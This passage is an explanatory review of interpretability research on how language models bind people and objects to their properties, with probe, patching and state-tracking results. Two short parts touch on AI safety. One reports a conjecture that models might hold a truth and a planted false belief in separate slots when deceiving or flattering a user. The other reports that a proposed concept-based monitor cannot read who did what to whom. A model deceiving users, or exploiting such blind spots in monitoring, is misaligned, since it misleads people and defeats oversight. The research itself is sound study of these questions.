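| Name: Ann | Ann's food | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | the word "pie" | pie |
| None of the patched information | Tim's food | tea |

Jam is the positional answer because Ann is second in the second text and jam is the second food in the first. Ale is the lexical answer because the first text says Ann loves ale. Pie is the reflexive answer because it is the right answer in the second text and also appears in the first.

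They ran this test on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, their music and their instruments. Two, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, did all ten tasks, on subjects ranging from laboratory experiments to Python dictionaries.

For the first and last groups in a list of 20, the patched position almost completely determined the answer. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B, and the name and the pointer determined many of the others. Some answers matched none of the three predictions, but these tended to be close to the patched position, such as the ninth or eleventh group when the patched position was the tenth.

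### Adding the mechanisms together

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula. The score for the answer in group *i* is

*Y*(*i*) = *w*_pos · N(*i*; *i*_P, σ²) + *w*_lex · [*i* = *i*_L] + *w*_ref · [*i* = *i*_R]

Here *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the groups that the position, the name and the pointer pick out. N is a bell curve centred on *i*_P, so the position also gives some support to nearby groups. The curve's width σ depends on where *i*_P is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each support only one group. The weights for the name and the pointer can differ from group to group.

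They fitted the formula to patching results, then compared its predictions with the model's probabilities for each possible answer in cases they had held back. On the music task with Gemma-2-2B, the full formula scored 95%. This score measures how similar the two sets of probabilities are (one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence), not how often the formula got the answer right. Giving all 20 answers the same probability scores about 50%. Using position alone scored lower, at 44%, because it put all the probability on one group. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position lowered the full formula's score to about 85%. Across two models and two tasks, the full formula scored between 92% and 96%.

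It makes sense that the mechanisms add up, because if a head's query and a token's key both contain an order number and a name, a match on either one raises the token's score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* tested a similar situation by training single attention heads to find a token by two separate features. Exchanging both features between two tokens' keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. When a head had too few dimensions to keep the two features apart, it represented them in shared dimensions. This is one way the two cues could get mixed together, though how often it happens in large models is unknown.

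Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the mechanisms affect each other, which the sum leaves out. For example, when the name identifies a group close to the patched position, the name's effect grows and the position's effect shrinks.

### Why the model needs a pointer to the answer

The reflexive mechanism looks circular, since the model seems to need the answer in order to find it. The mechanism exists because attention only goes backwards.

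To answer "What does Tim love?", an attention head can look for a food with Tim's name attached. This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the activation at "Tim" can't have "tea" attached.

The model can still find "Tim" in two steps. When it reads "tea" in the list, an attention head copies a pointer to "Tim" into the activation there. When "tea" appears again in the question, another head copies the pointer from the first "tea" to the second. The model then moves the pointer to the last token and uses it there to retrieve "Tim".

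The model can also get around the problem by using position, because "tea" and "Tim" can share a number. That may be enough in a short list. But the numbers become vague in the middle of a long list, where only the pointer can precisely retrieve an answer that came earlier than the word in the question.

The results fit this explanation. In sentences that listed a musician, a kind of music and an instrument, in that order, the model relied mainly on the pointer when the answer was the musician, mainly on the name when it was the instrument, and on both when it was the music. The "name" here is whatever words the question mentions, such as the instrument. For questions about the musician, removing the pointer from the formula lowered the agreement from 95% to 69%, while removing the name hardly changed it.

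Gur-Arieh and colleagues got more direct evidence by blocking attention on the boxes task. In layers 8 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier appearance in the list and to the token right after that. Accuracy fell to 6% when the answer came before that word in the list. When the answer came after it, accuracy was still 90% even if they blocked the word in the question from attending to anything in the list at every layer, so the word itself was enough for the model to look up the answer.

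The researchers also tested whether the patched activation contained the answer or only a pointer to it. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which the first text never mentions. If the activation already contained the word, the model should answer "cod". It did not, apparently because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they patched the next layer, where the model had already retrieved the word, it did answer "cod".

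### Confusion in the middle of a list

These results suggest that if a model mixes up people in a long list, it should do so mostly in the middle of the list and usually confuse a person with a neighbour. If asked about the tenth person, for example, it would be more likely to give the ninth or eleventh person's attribute than the second's. This misbinding would arise only at the lookup.

The number of people matters more than the amount of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to shorter lists until they were as long as a list of 20, and the results were much the same as without the filler. Probes were also less accurate at telling the middle groups apart as the list grew, while the first and last groups remained easy to separate.

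However, the models in this research rarely make such mistakes. In *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy stays above 98% as the list grows, even as the models rely less on position. The models confused neighbours when the researchers patched in a position that conflicted with the name and the pointer. In ordinary text the three agree, and when the researchers made the position agree with either of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer that those two indicated.

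A vague position should therefore cause errors mainly when the other cues are weak or missing. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in a name or pointer that matched nothing in the first text, the model relied on position instead, and its answers were scattered around the right place. Two people with the same name might cause similar errors, because the name would match both. The experiments did not test this, because every name in a list was different.

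Long stretches of other text also weaken the lexical mechanism. The pattern held up well even when filler between the groups made the text ten times as long. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the name had less influence, and position carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for its first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents. This is plausible, but they deliberately used filler sentences with no people or objects to keep track of, while real documents contain many.

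*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found a similar fading with distance in texts about two things, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. Where the text mentioned one of them, probes could read its colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper attributes this to the model going back to the original sentence when it reaches a question, instead of carrying a separate record for each entity forward through the text.

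## Can one point in the text carry two individuals?

Probes could read two objects' colours at a mention of just one of them, so one activation can hold information about more than one entity. To use that information, the model has to link each property to the right entity. If the activation at "cool" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." contains both tallness and coolness, something has to mark the tallness as Alice's.

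In an April 2026 study, Bogdan and Lindsey found that the model does this with separate sets of directions, which they call slots. The current-entity slot holds information about whoever the text is describing at that point, and the prior-entity slot holds information about the person described just before. At "cool", Bob's trait is in the current-entity slot and Alice's is in the prior-entity slot. When the text moves on to Carol, the same two slots hold Carol's trait and Bob's.

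### A probe with several slots

An ordinary linear probe has one set of directions for traits, so it gives the same answer for an activation no matter which character the question is about. Bogdan and Lindsey built a probe from several linear classifiers, one per slot, and training determined which classifier to use for which character.

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 traits. The descriptions showed these traits through habits, such as dissecting conversations hours after they end or waking at dawn without an alarm. They collected the activations at the four full stops in each description. From each activation, the probe had to predict the trait of every character described so far.

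Write *h*_t for the activation at full stop *t*. Slot *k* turns it into a score *s*_k(*x*, *h*_t) for each trait *x*. In simplified notation, the probe's score for character *e* having trait *x* is

*S*(*x*; *t*, *e*) = Σ_k *r*_k(*t*, *e*) · *s*_k(*x*, *h*_t)

The routing probabilities *r*_k(*t*, *e*), which add up to one, set how much slot *k* counts when the question is about character *e* and the activation comes from full stop *t*. Training sets the classifiers and the routing together, but each classifier has to work at every full stop in the text. The probe learned during training to keep one slot for the current character and another for the previous one, without that division being specified in advance.

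Bogdan and Lindsey varied the number of slots and tried two other models. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent, averaged over all characters and full stops. Random guessing among 15 traits would be about 7% accurate.

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
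| 7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 51.3 |

These scores look low because most of the questions are about characters from much earlier in the text. With eight characters, there are 36 ways to pair a description with a character the text has already introduced, and only 8 of them pair a description with the character it describes. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the others would score about 27%. If it also always got the previous character right, it would score about 46%. The real scores with one and two slots are close to these, which suggests that the probe mostly reads the current and previous characters.

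The third slot helps partly because it picks up the first character in the list, who stays readable long after the characters that follow become hard to read. Further slots add little. Bogdan and Lindsey also trained an independent classifier for every combination of full stop and character. These classifiers scored 50.3% overall and showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't come from how the multi-slot probe shares its classifiers.

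The correlation between the current-entity and prior-entity slots was only 0.11. The model therefore rewrites Alice's trait in different directions from those it now uses for Bob's, rather than leaving a fainter copy in the same ones. Because "tall" in one slot looks almost nothing like "tall" in the other, the model is unlikely to mix up the two slots.

### What the model uses the prior-entity slot for

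Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the prior-entity slot, with four kinds of question about short lists of characters.

The researchers asked the model questions such as who came after Alice in a list. If the list includes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave.", the right answer is Bob. In a second list, Alice and Carol trade places, so David comes after Alice. The sentences about Bob and David are the same in both lists, but each follows a different person. When the researchers copied the activations for those two sentences from the second list into the first, the model's answer shifted from "Bob" towards "David".

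Copying only the keys had more effect than copying only the values. This makes sense if an attention head matches keys to find tokens where the previous character is Alice, then reads only who is being described there.

Another question was whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. In the 200 lists for this test, none did. To make it seem that Bob, who is cool, came after someone uncool, Bogdan and Lindsey steered the activation at "cool". Let *v*(*x*) be the average activation at a trait word when the previous character has trait *x*. They added

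Δ = 0.1 × [*v*(uncool) − *v*(tall)]

Adding Δ removes some of "the previous character is tall" and adds some of "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, while subtracting Δ made it less likely. They used steering because patching could have copied over a conflict that the model had already detected in the other text.

The steering worked when applied to the input of the MLPs, but not when applied to the keys and values. An MLP processes one token at a time, so it can compare Alice with Bob only if information about both is at the same token. This may be one reason why models copy a person's traits to later tokens.

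The other two questions were whether anyone in the list was tall and what the tall character was called. The prior-entity slot at Bob's tokens holds Alice's name as well as her height, but patching those tokens had almost no effect on either answer. Steering the prior-entity slot also made no difference when the researchers asked the model to recite the whole list.

Bogdan and Lindsey cautiously compare this to blindsight, a condition in which people react to things they can't report seeing. The model may also use only the current-entity slot for such questions because doing so avoids misbinding. If it searched every slot for "tall", it would find a match at Bob's tokens as well as Alice's, and might answer that Bob is the tall one. No experiment has tested this explanation.

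Models can sometimes be made to use information that they otherwise leave unused. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) steered eight open models towards the answer that a probe read from the activations, which raised accuracy on a pairing task by an average of 17 percentage points.

### Two people and one word

In these lists, each trait word describes only one character. Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences in which two people share a word:

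"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares", where the answer is "food". The model can't link food to Alice's preparing or to Bob's consuming before it reaches the word "food", because neither fact is complete until then.

As with "John loves Mary", simply adding the vectors would lose who does what, so the activation at "food" must somehow record which individual goes with which verb.

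There were 100 versions of the text and four questions about each, which makes 400 prompts. Two other versions of the sentences served as controls:

- In the separated version, each fact has its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models got nearly everything right.
- In the flipped version, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model can then put "prepared food" at "Alice" and "consumed food" at "Bob", so no single word has to carry both facts. Models did much better here than on the original sentences.

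The models could handle the flipped version, which also has two people and one object in a sentence, so the difficulty seems to come from linking two people to the same word.

Guessing between food and drinks gets half the questions right, but even 75% would not show that a model had understood the sentences. Suppose a model links "food" only to Bob consuming it and "drinks" only to Alice consuming them. It gets both questions about consuming right and has to guess on the two about preparing, getting one of them right on average. It would then score 75% without linking two people to one word.

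Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the comparison, scored barely above chance. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are much larger but also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and did better than weaker models from the same companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively. The two successful models date from November 2025, so we can learn little from this result about the limits of newer ones.

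The researchers wrote the start of each answer, so the models had to produce the object straight away. A model that can reason in writing first could restate the sentence as two separate facts, turning it into the easy version. The results therefore show that models fail when they must interpret the sentence without working through it in writing, and they may rarely fail this way when they can reason first.

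Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways in which the successful models might do it:

- The model might combine each person and verb into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares", and keep both vectors at "food". This is close to Smolensky's idea of multiplying before adding.
- It might use slots, with Alice and "prepares" in one slot and Bob and "consumes" in another.
- It might avoid the problem by spreading the facts over neighbouring tokens, with one at "food" and the other at the full stop after it.

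Nobody has tested these explanations. The models that succeed are closed, so outside researchers can't examine their activations, and the open models that researchers could examine mostly fail at the task.

### Who did what to whom

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied a related problem in newer open models, including Qwen3.6-27B. Their sentences described one person doing something to another, such as a doctor and a nurse. They varied the grammar and the order of the two people, so word order alone could not show who did it.

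At the last token of the sentence, probes identified who acted and who was acted on with 98 to 99% accuracy in all three models tested. One point in the text can therefore carry two people and the relation between them. However, a probe trained on some pairs and tested on another was right only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had not learned a general direction for the one who acted.

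The study's main aim was to test a proposal for monitoring models by reading a small set of directions, each of which makes the model more likely to say a particular word. These directions would give a list of the concepts the model is working with. Probes that used these directions alone identified the doer only 57 to 59% of the time, slightly less often than probes that used the same number of random directions. Such a monitor might show that the model is processing something about a doctor, a nurse and a treatment, but not who treated whom.

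These directions still play a part in at least one model. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten directions most active at the person's name, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about who did what fell from 99% to 74%. Removing random directions did no comparable damage. The other two models showed no clear drop of this kind. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT had extra training on following instructions, which may explain the difference, but this study isn't enough to tell.

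### When two speakers take turns

Bogdan and Lindsey also set up a game in which the user and the assistant took turns describing a total of eight characters, instead of one person describing them all. Overall accuracy was almost the same as before, at 29.2% with one slot and 56.4% with four.

The current-entity and prior-entity slots were still there. Qwen3-32B also had a slot for a character that the current speaker, whether that was the user or the assistant, had described in an earlier turn. Another slot held the first character and, it seems, characters described by the other speaker. The slots therefore depend on who is speaking, and none is permanently assigned to the user or the assistant.

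These extra slots are less dependable than the main two. They differed between the Qwen and Llama models, and the small Qwen3-0.6B didn't have them. The tidy structure also broke down when each speaker described several characters in one turn.

In another version of the game, the user and the assistant each used one of their turns to describe themselves. Bogdan and Lindsey found no sign that a model keeps information about itself, or about the person it is talking to, in a special place. The traits were in the same slots as those of invented characters, and the probe read them about equally well. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct gave the same result. The only asymmetry was that characters described by the user stayed readable slightly longer than those described by the assistant, whether or not the speakers were describing themselves. This might come from training the assistant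 to respond to what the user has just written.

No independent group appears to have repeated the slot experiments, but *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers generated conversations in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. For each of 171 emotions, they found the directions for the human's emotion and the assistant's, on both the human's turns and the assistant's.

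The direction for the current speaker's sadness was very similar whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The directions for the other speaker's sadness also matched across the two roles. But the current-speaker and other-speaker directions were almost at right angles to each other. The researchers got much the same directions when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the directions are not specific to the human and the assistant.

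This is supporting evidence rather than a replication, because it concerns the emotions of people in a conversation, not the traits of people in a list, and the two studies share a senior author, Jack Lindsey. Still, it shows a similar arrangement in a closed model that Bogdan and Lindsey could test only through its answers.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotion that a probe could read at every token, even when the character was talking about something else. They trained a probe on conversations in which characters hid their emotions, discussed neutral topics or talked about other people. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of conversation. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training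 conversations. The researchers suggest that the model may instead retrieve the information from earlier keys and values when it is needed, much as in a lookback.

### Could slots hold two points of view?

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots could also help explain sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and persuasion. A model that deceives someone might need to represent both the truth and the false belief it is trying to create, and could keep these in different slots. They propose looking for cases where the user's opinion is present at the assistant's tokens while the assistant claims to be reasoning independently.

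This is a conjecture. The experiments used traits of invented characters, such as being tall or brave, and none involved a lie, a false belief or a user with an opinion. Keeping track of two people's traits is also a different problem from keeping track of two views of the same thing.

For that second problem, the evidence points to the arrangement that Steele and colleagues found for Anna's belief about the cup, with shared directions for the colour and separate ones for choosing between belief and reality. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* extended this finding to paintings, stories and the past. Directions trained to control the choice for one kind of setting also controlled it for the others. If models treat a user's opinion in the same way, a search for a "user slot" might find nothing even when the opinion influences the answer.

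Finding the opinion at the assistant's tokens wouldn't be enough either, because the model might not use it, as with Alice's height at Bob's tokens. Researchers would have to change the opinion there and see whether that changes the answer.

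## What happens when facts about an individual change?

In the examples so far, every fact stayed true until the end of the text. But people move house, change jobs and give things away. If Bob moves from Thailand to Peru halfway through a story, and the model is then asked for the capital of the country where he lives, it has to answer "Lima", even though "Thailand" is still in the text with Bob's marker on it.

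Most research on this uses boxes instead of people. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a task with seven boxes and 100 everyday objects. Each text lists what is in the boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. Here is a short example with three of the boxes:

| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
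|---|---|---|---|
| Starting contents | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The model gets only the starting contents and the operations, and must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". An answer is correct only if it lists the peach, the watch and the apple, and nothing else.

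Kim and Schuster looked separately at boxes whose contents had changed, because a model can get the unchanged ones right by copying the starting list. To show how much this matters, they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, in which a probe read the contents of beakers from a model's activations with about 75% accuracy. In almost 88% of all cases, the beaker ended up either with its starting contents or empty. In the remaining cases, the probe was right only 3% of the time.

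### Early results and the role of code

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's starting contents. The best GPT-3.5 model did much better, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code, and all of them, including one not trained on human feedback, beat the GPT-3 models. Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code teaches a model to track changes because writing correct code requires tracking the values of variables.

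*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open models with versions that had further training on code. The code versions of DeepSeek 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B were consistently better at tracking boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B.

Further training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. The arithmetic training that helped Llama-7B with unchanging boxes in the study by Prakash and colleagues hardly helped here. When at least one operation affected the box, it raised accuracy from 4.3% to 5.9%, which was no better than guessing. The experiments here included no models with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, so part of the benefit of training on code may simply come from more training.

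### No running record

A person doing this task might picture the boxes and update the picture after each sentence. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do something similar. They mostly studied CodeLlama-13B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-70B.

If a model keeps a complete record, its activation at the last word before the answer should encode the contents of every box, whichever box the question is about. The researchers trained one probe per object to read from this activation which box the object was in, if any. A second set of probes read only whether each object was in the box the question was about. For objects the text had mentioned, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

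The task was easier for the second set of probes, and the 90% overstates how well they did. Most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so "no" is often the correct answer. When these probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right 57% of the time, and they found 63% of the objects that were there.

Tang and colleagues also used probes to try to read a box's current contents from the token for its number in each earlier operation. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. This suggests that the model gathers a box's contents mainly after the question names the box. But the researchers probed these earlier tokens only at the last layer, so they could have missed a record of the contents in the middle layers.

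Probe results fit a model that combines all the operations at once, rather than one that applies them one at a time, from layer to layer, after it reaches the question. If the model applied them one at a time, early layers would contain "peach" for Box 1 in the example, later ones "peach, watch", and still later ones "peach, watch, apple". Probes for the earlier contents should then work best in earlier layers. Instead, they worked best at about the same layers as probes for the final contents, though not as well.

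However, the models were not very good at the task. With the prompts used for probing, Llama-3.1-70B correctly gave a box's full contents only 26 to 56% of the time, depending on the number of operations. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to between 57 and 91%. The test across layers used only texts the models got right, but a model that does the task reliably might work differently.

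### Removing an object

The model handles putting an object into a box much like the static retrieval described earlier. It finds both the peach and the watch by their positions in the text, and represents those positions along nearly the same directions.

Removal is harder because the model can't go back and change the activation at the first "jar". Something later in the text has to stop it from answering "jar".

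Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence about removing an object from a box. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell behind the others. Surprisingly, it also fell behind, though by less, when the question was about a different box.

Probes could detect an object's removal at both its name and the box number in the removal sentence. When the researchers erased this information only at "jar", the model often included the jar in its answer again, but erasing it only at the box number did not have this effect. The tag the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed from everywhere, rather than specifically from Box 2. The same happened when a text moved an object out of a box.

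The original task hid this flaw because each object was in only one box. Tang and colleagues worked out three situations in which the tag should make the model leave out an object that it should include:

- **Wrong box:** The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes a hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two alike:** Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
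- **Put back:** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

They wrote 300 texts for each situation. When a model made the predicted error, they erased the tag at the object's name in a single layer and checked whether the object came back.

| Situation | Error rate, CodeLlama-13B | Error rate, Llama-3.1-70B | Errors repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Errors repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
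|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two alike | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two pills are the clearest evidence. The larger model got most of them right, so it must also have some information about which box the removal applies to. The wrong-box texts are less clear, because a reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3 and treat the hat as removed.

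The repair rarely worked for CodeLlama-13B in texts where the peach was put back. This is probably because the model also has to work out that the peach went back after the removal rather than before it, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that. The 50% for Llama-3.1-70B means little because the model made this error in only about three texts.

The tag doesn't seem to be a side effect of code training, since Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, and Tang and colleagues list both as models without code training.

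If models treat people the same way, a text in which Dr Patel the dentist leaves a clinic could make a model drop Dr Patel the surgeon from the staff too. This would look like a merge, even if the model had kept the two doctors separate until then. Tang and colleagues tested only objects, so this is only a prediction.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

In Tang and colleagues' texts, the description of each operation names the object it affects. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies swaps, where the text doesn't name the objects again. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of Boxes R and S are then swapped, and the model has to answer what is in Box R.

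Suppose the model numbers the boxes and their objects 0, 1 and 2. It could update its whole record as soon as it reads about the swap. Or it could leave the original numbers alone and apply a rule when the question comes:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

Box R has number 0, the rule changes this to 1, and the object with number 1 is the sock.

Patching supported the second account. Information about the sock went straight from the word "sock" in the original list to the answer, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. Patching the activation right after that sentence mainly affected answers about one box. Patching the last token before the answer had a stronger effect and affected answers about all three boxes.

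In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of answers right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 of 1,024 heads got 84%, against 99% for the full model. One group of heads seems to work like the pointer in a lookback. When Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention pattern in Gemma-2-9B with the one from a text that listed the boxes in a different order, the model shifted towards "rabbit".

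The details differ between models. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the number in either the queries or the keys redirected the heads, and changing both made the two effects cancel out, as expected if the heads match queries against keys. The same pattern was weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In two Llama models, changing the keys accounted for most of the effect, and the effects did not cancel out when both were changed.

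Each of the main texts contained only one swap. If several swaps affected the same box, the model would have to combine several rules in the right order, and this study doesn't show how it would do that.

### Models trained to follow many changes

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to track the order of three or five objects. The models received sequences of 100 rearrangements and had to give the objects' order after each one.

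Applying 100 rearrangements one layer at a time would take about 100 layers. Instead, many of the models seemed to combine neighbouring rearrangements first:

*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄ = (*a*₁*a*₂)(*a*₃*a*₄)

This works because the rearrangements can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. One layer combines them into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so seven doublings are enough for 100 rearrangements.

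Other models first computed whether the number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar grouping method to choose among the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that used only grouping generally did better on long sequences.

The evidence came from probes and patching. The length of sequence for which the correct order could be read grew roughly exponentially across the layers, as the grouping method predicts. Li and colleagues caution that other methods could produce the same pattern.

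These models build up intermediate results across layers, which Tang and colleagues did not find in ordinary language models. They suggest one likely reason, which is that the texts they used name the objects. If the last sentence about the apple moves it to Box 1, that sentence is enough to locate the apple. When the rearrangements don't name the objects, an object's final place can depend on every step.

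Training may also matter, because Li and colleagues' models had to give the correct order after every step, and ordinary text rarely requires anything similar. Neither study varied these two factors separately.

Kim and Schuster's results fit the explanation about names. When they added operations that moved everything from one box to another without naming the objects, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly toward chance as the number of operations grew. A T5 model they had trained on the task was otherwise nearly perfect, but it made almost all its mistakes on examples that required interpreting these operations.

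### How models compare with human readers

Lists of boxes are unlike most things people read. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Anna puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it in the box with the postcard. The question is where one of the objects ended up.

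The stories had five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. The 48 human readers did the first four levels, with 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Some questions were open, and others offered two possible answers. For the two-answer questions, the researchers gave each model two continuations of the story and checked which one it assigned a higher probability.

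People's accuracy fell from 87% at the first level to 65% at the fourth on open questions, and from 89% to 76% on choice questions. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the number of things to track seems to matter more than the length of the story.

Smaller models also did worse on harder stories. On choice questions, the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 18 percentage points lower at the hardest level than at the easiest, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored only 7 points lower. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect at every level, including the one that people didn't attempt.

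The size at which models overtake people depends on the type of question. On choice questions, Pythia's accuracy rose from 54% with 70 million parameters to 90% with 12 billion, and Drożdż and Heilbron report that it reached human level at 410 million. But Pythia did no better than chance on open questions. OLMo 2 models trained to follow instructions answered 66% of the open questions correctly with 13 billion parameters and 94% with 32 billion. The human average was 75%, though the models' scores include the hardest level.

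The comparison also favours the models, because they have access to every word in the story when they answer. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text.

Models can score well here without keeping a running record, because the last sentence that places an object usually gives the answer and a model can look it up when asked. Replacing familiar objects with invented words or absurd objects, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where familiar objects usually go.

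The results also weaken the case for specialised code training, since Pythia learned mainly from ordinary language. But the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some code, so the results don't show that a model needs none at all.

### Writing out the steps

The models discussed so far had to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing could instead list the contents of every box after each operation. It would then need only the latest list and the next operation to make each update, and the text would serve as the running record that seems to be missing from the activations. Writing also allows more computation, because the model runs through its fixed number of layers again for every token it writes.

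Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning also helps by breaking a long sequence of operations into short stretches, since the information that probes could read at the box number became weaker as the text described more operations. They didn't test this explanation on a model that was reasoning in writing. It also doesn't explain removal very well, because the model uses the tag at the object's name, which stayed about equally strong throughout the text.

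Even listing all the boxes in the final answer, without intermediate steps, can help. When two operations had affected the box in question, CodeLlama-13B's accuracy rose from 12% to 38% if it listed every box instead of only that one. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose only from 74% to 79%, and it fell with some other numbers of operations.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on four kinds of change. The tests used variables, but each kind has an equivalent for people:

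| Kind of fact or change | Variables | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | *x* is 4 | Alice lives in Rome | Strong |
| New value replaces the old one | *x* becomes 2 | Alice moves to Oslo | Strong |
| New value depends on the old one | *x* goes up by 5 | Alice moves up two floors | Falls to chance in long texts |
| Two values change places | *x* and *y* swap | Alice and Bob swap flats | Falls to chance in long texts |

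The drop to chance came at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper describes these as reasoning models, so the ability to reason in writing doesn't guarantee success at those lengths, though more reasoning might help. In ordinary texts about people, a new job or address usually replaces the old one, and these models handled that kind of change well.

Some recurrent networks are designed differently, with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token and could use to keep a running record. When the researchers trained small networks of this kind directly on the tasks, the networks learned all four kinds of change at the lengths they had trained on. But models trained on general text, with the same kind of memory, performed at chance on swaps even in short sequences, because general training had not taught them to use the memory for this.

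## How does a model tell people it learned about in training apart?

Bob and Carla exist only in the stories that mention them, so a model can tell them apart by their order of appearance. But a model learns about Marie Curie from many separate texts, some of which use her birth name, Maria Skłodowska, and the training data has no labels showing that these texts are about the same person.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into ambiguity and variability. Ambiguity means that one name can refer to several entities, as "Oxford" can mean the city or the university. Variability means that one entity has several names, as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same rugby team. Ambiguity can lead a model to merge the two Oxfords into one entity, and variability can lead it to split the rugby team into two,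 so that facts it learned under one name are missing under the other.

Both are matters of degree. Sakata and colleagues measure a name's ambiguity with the formula

*H* = −Σ *p*_i log *p*_i

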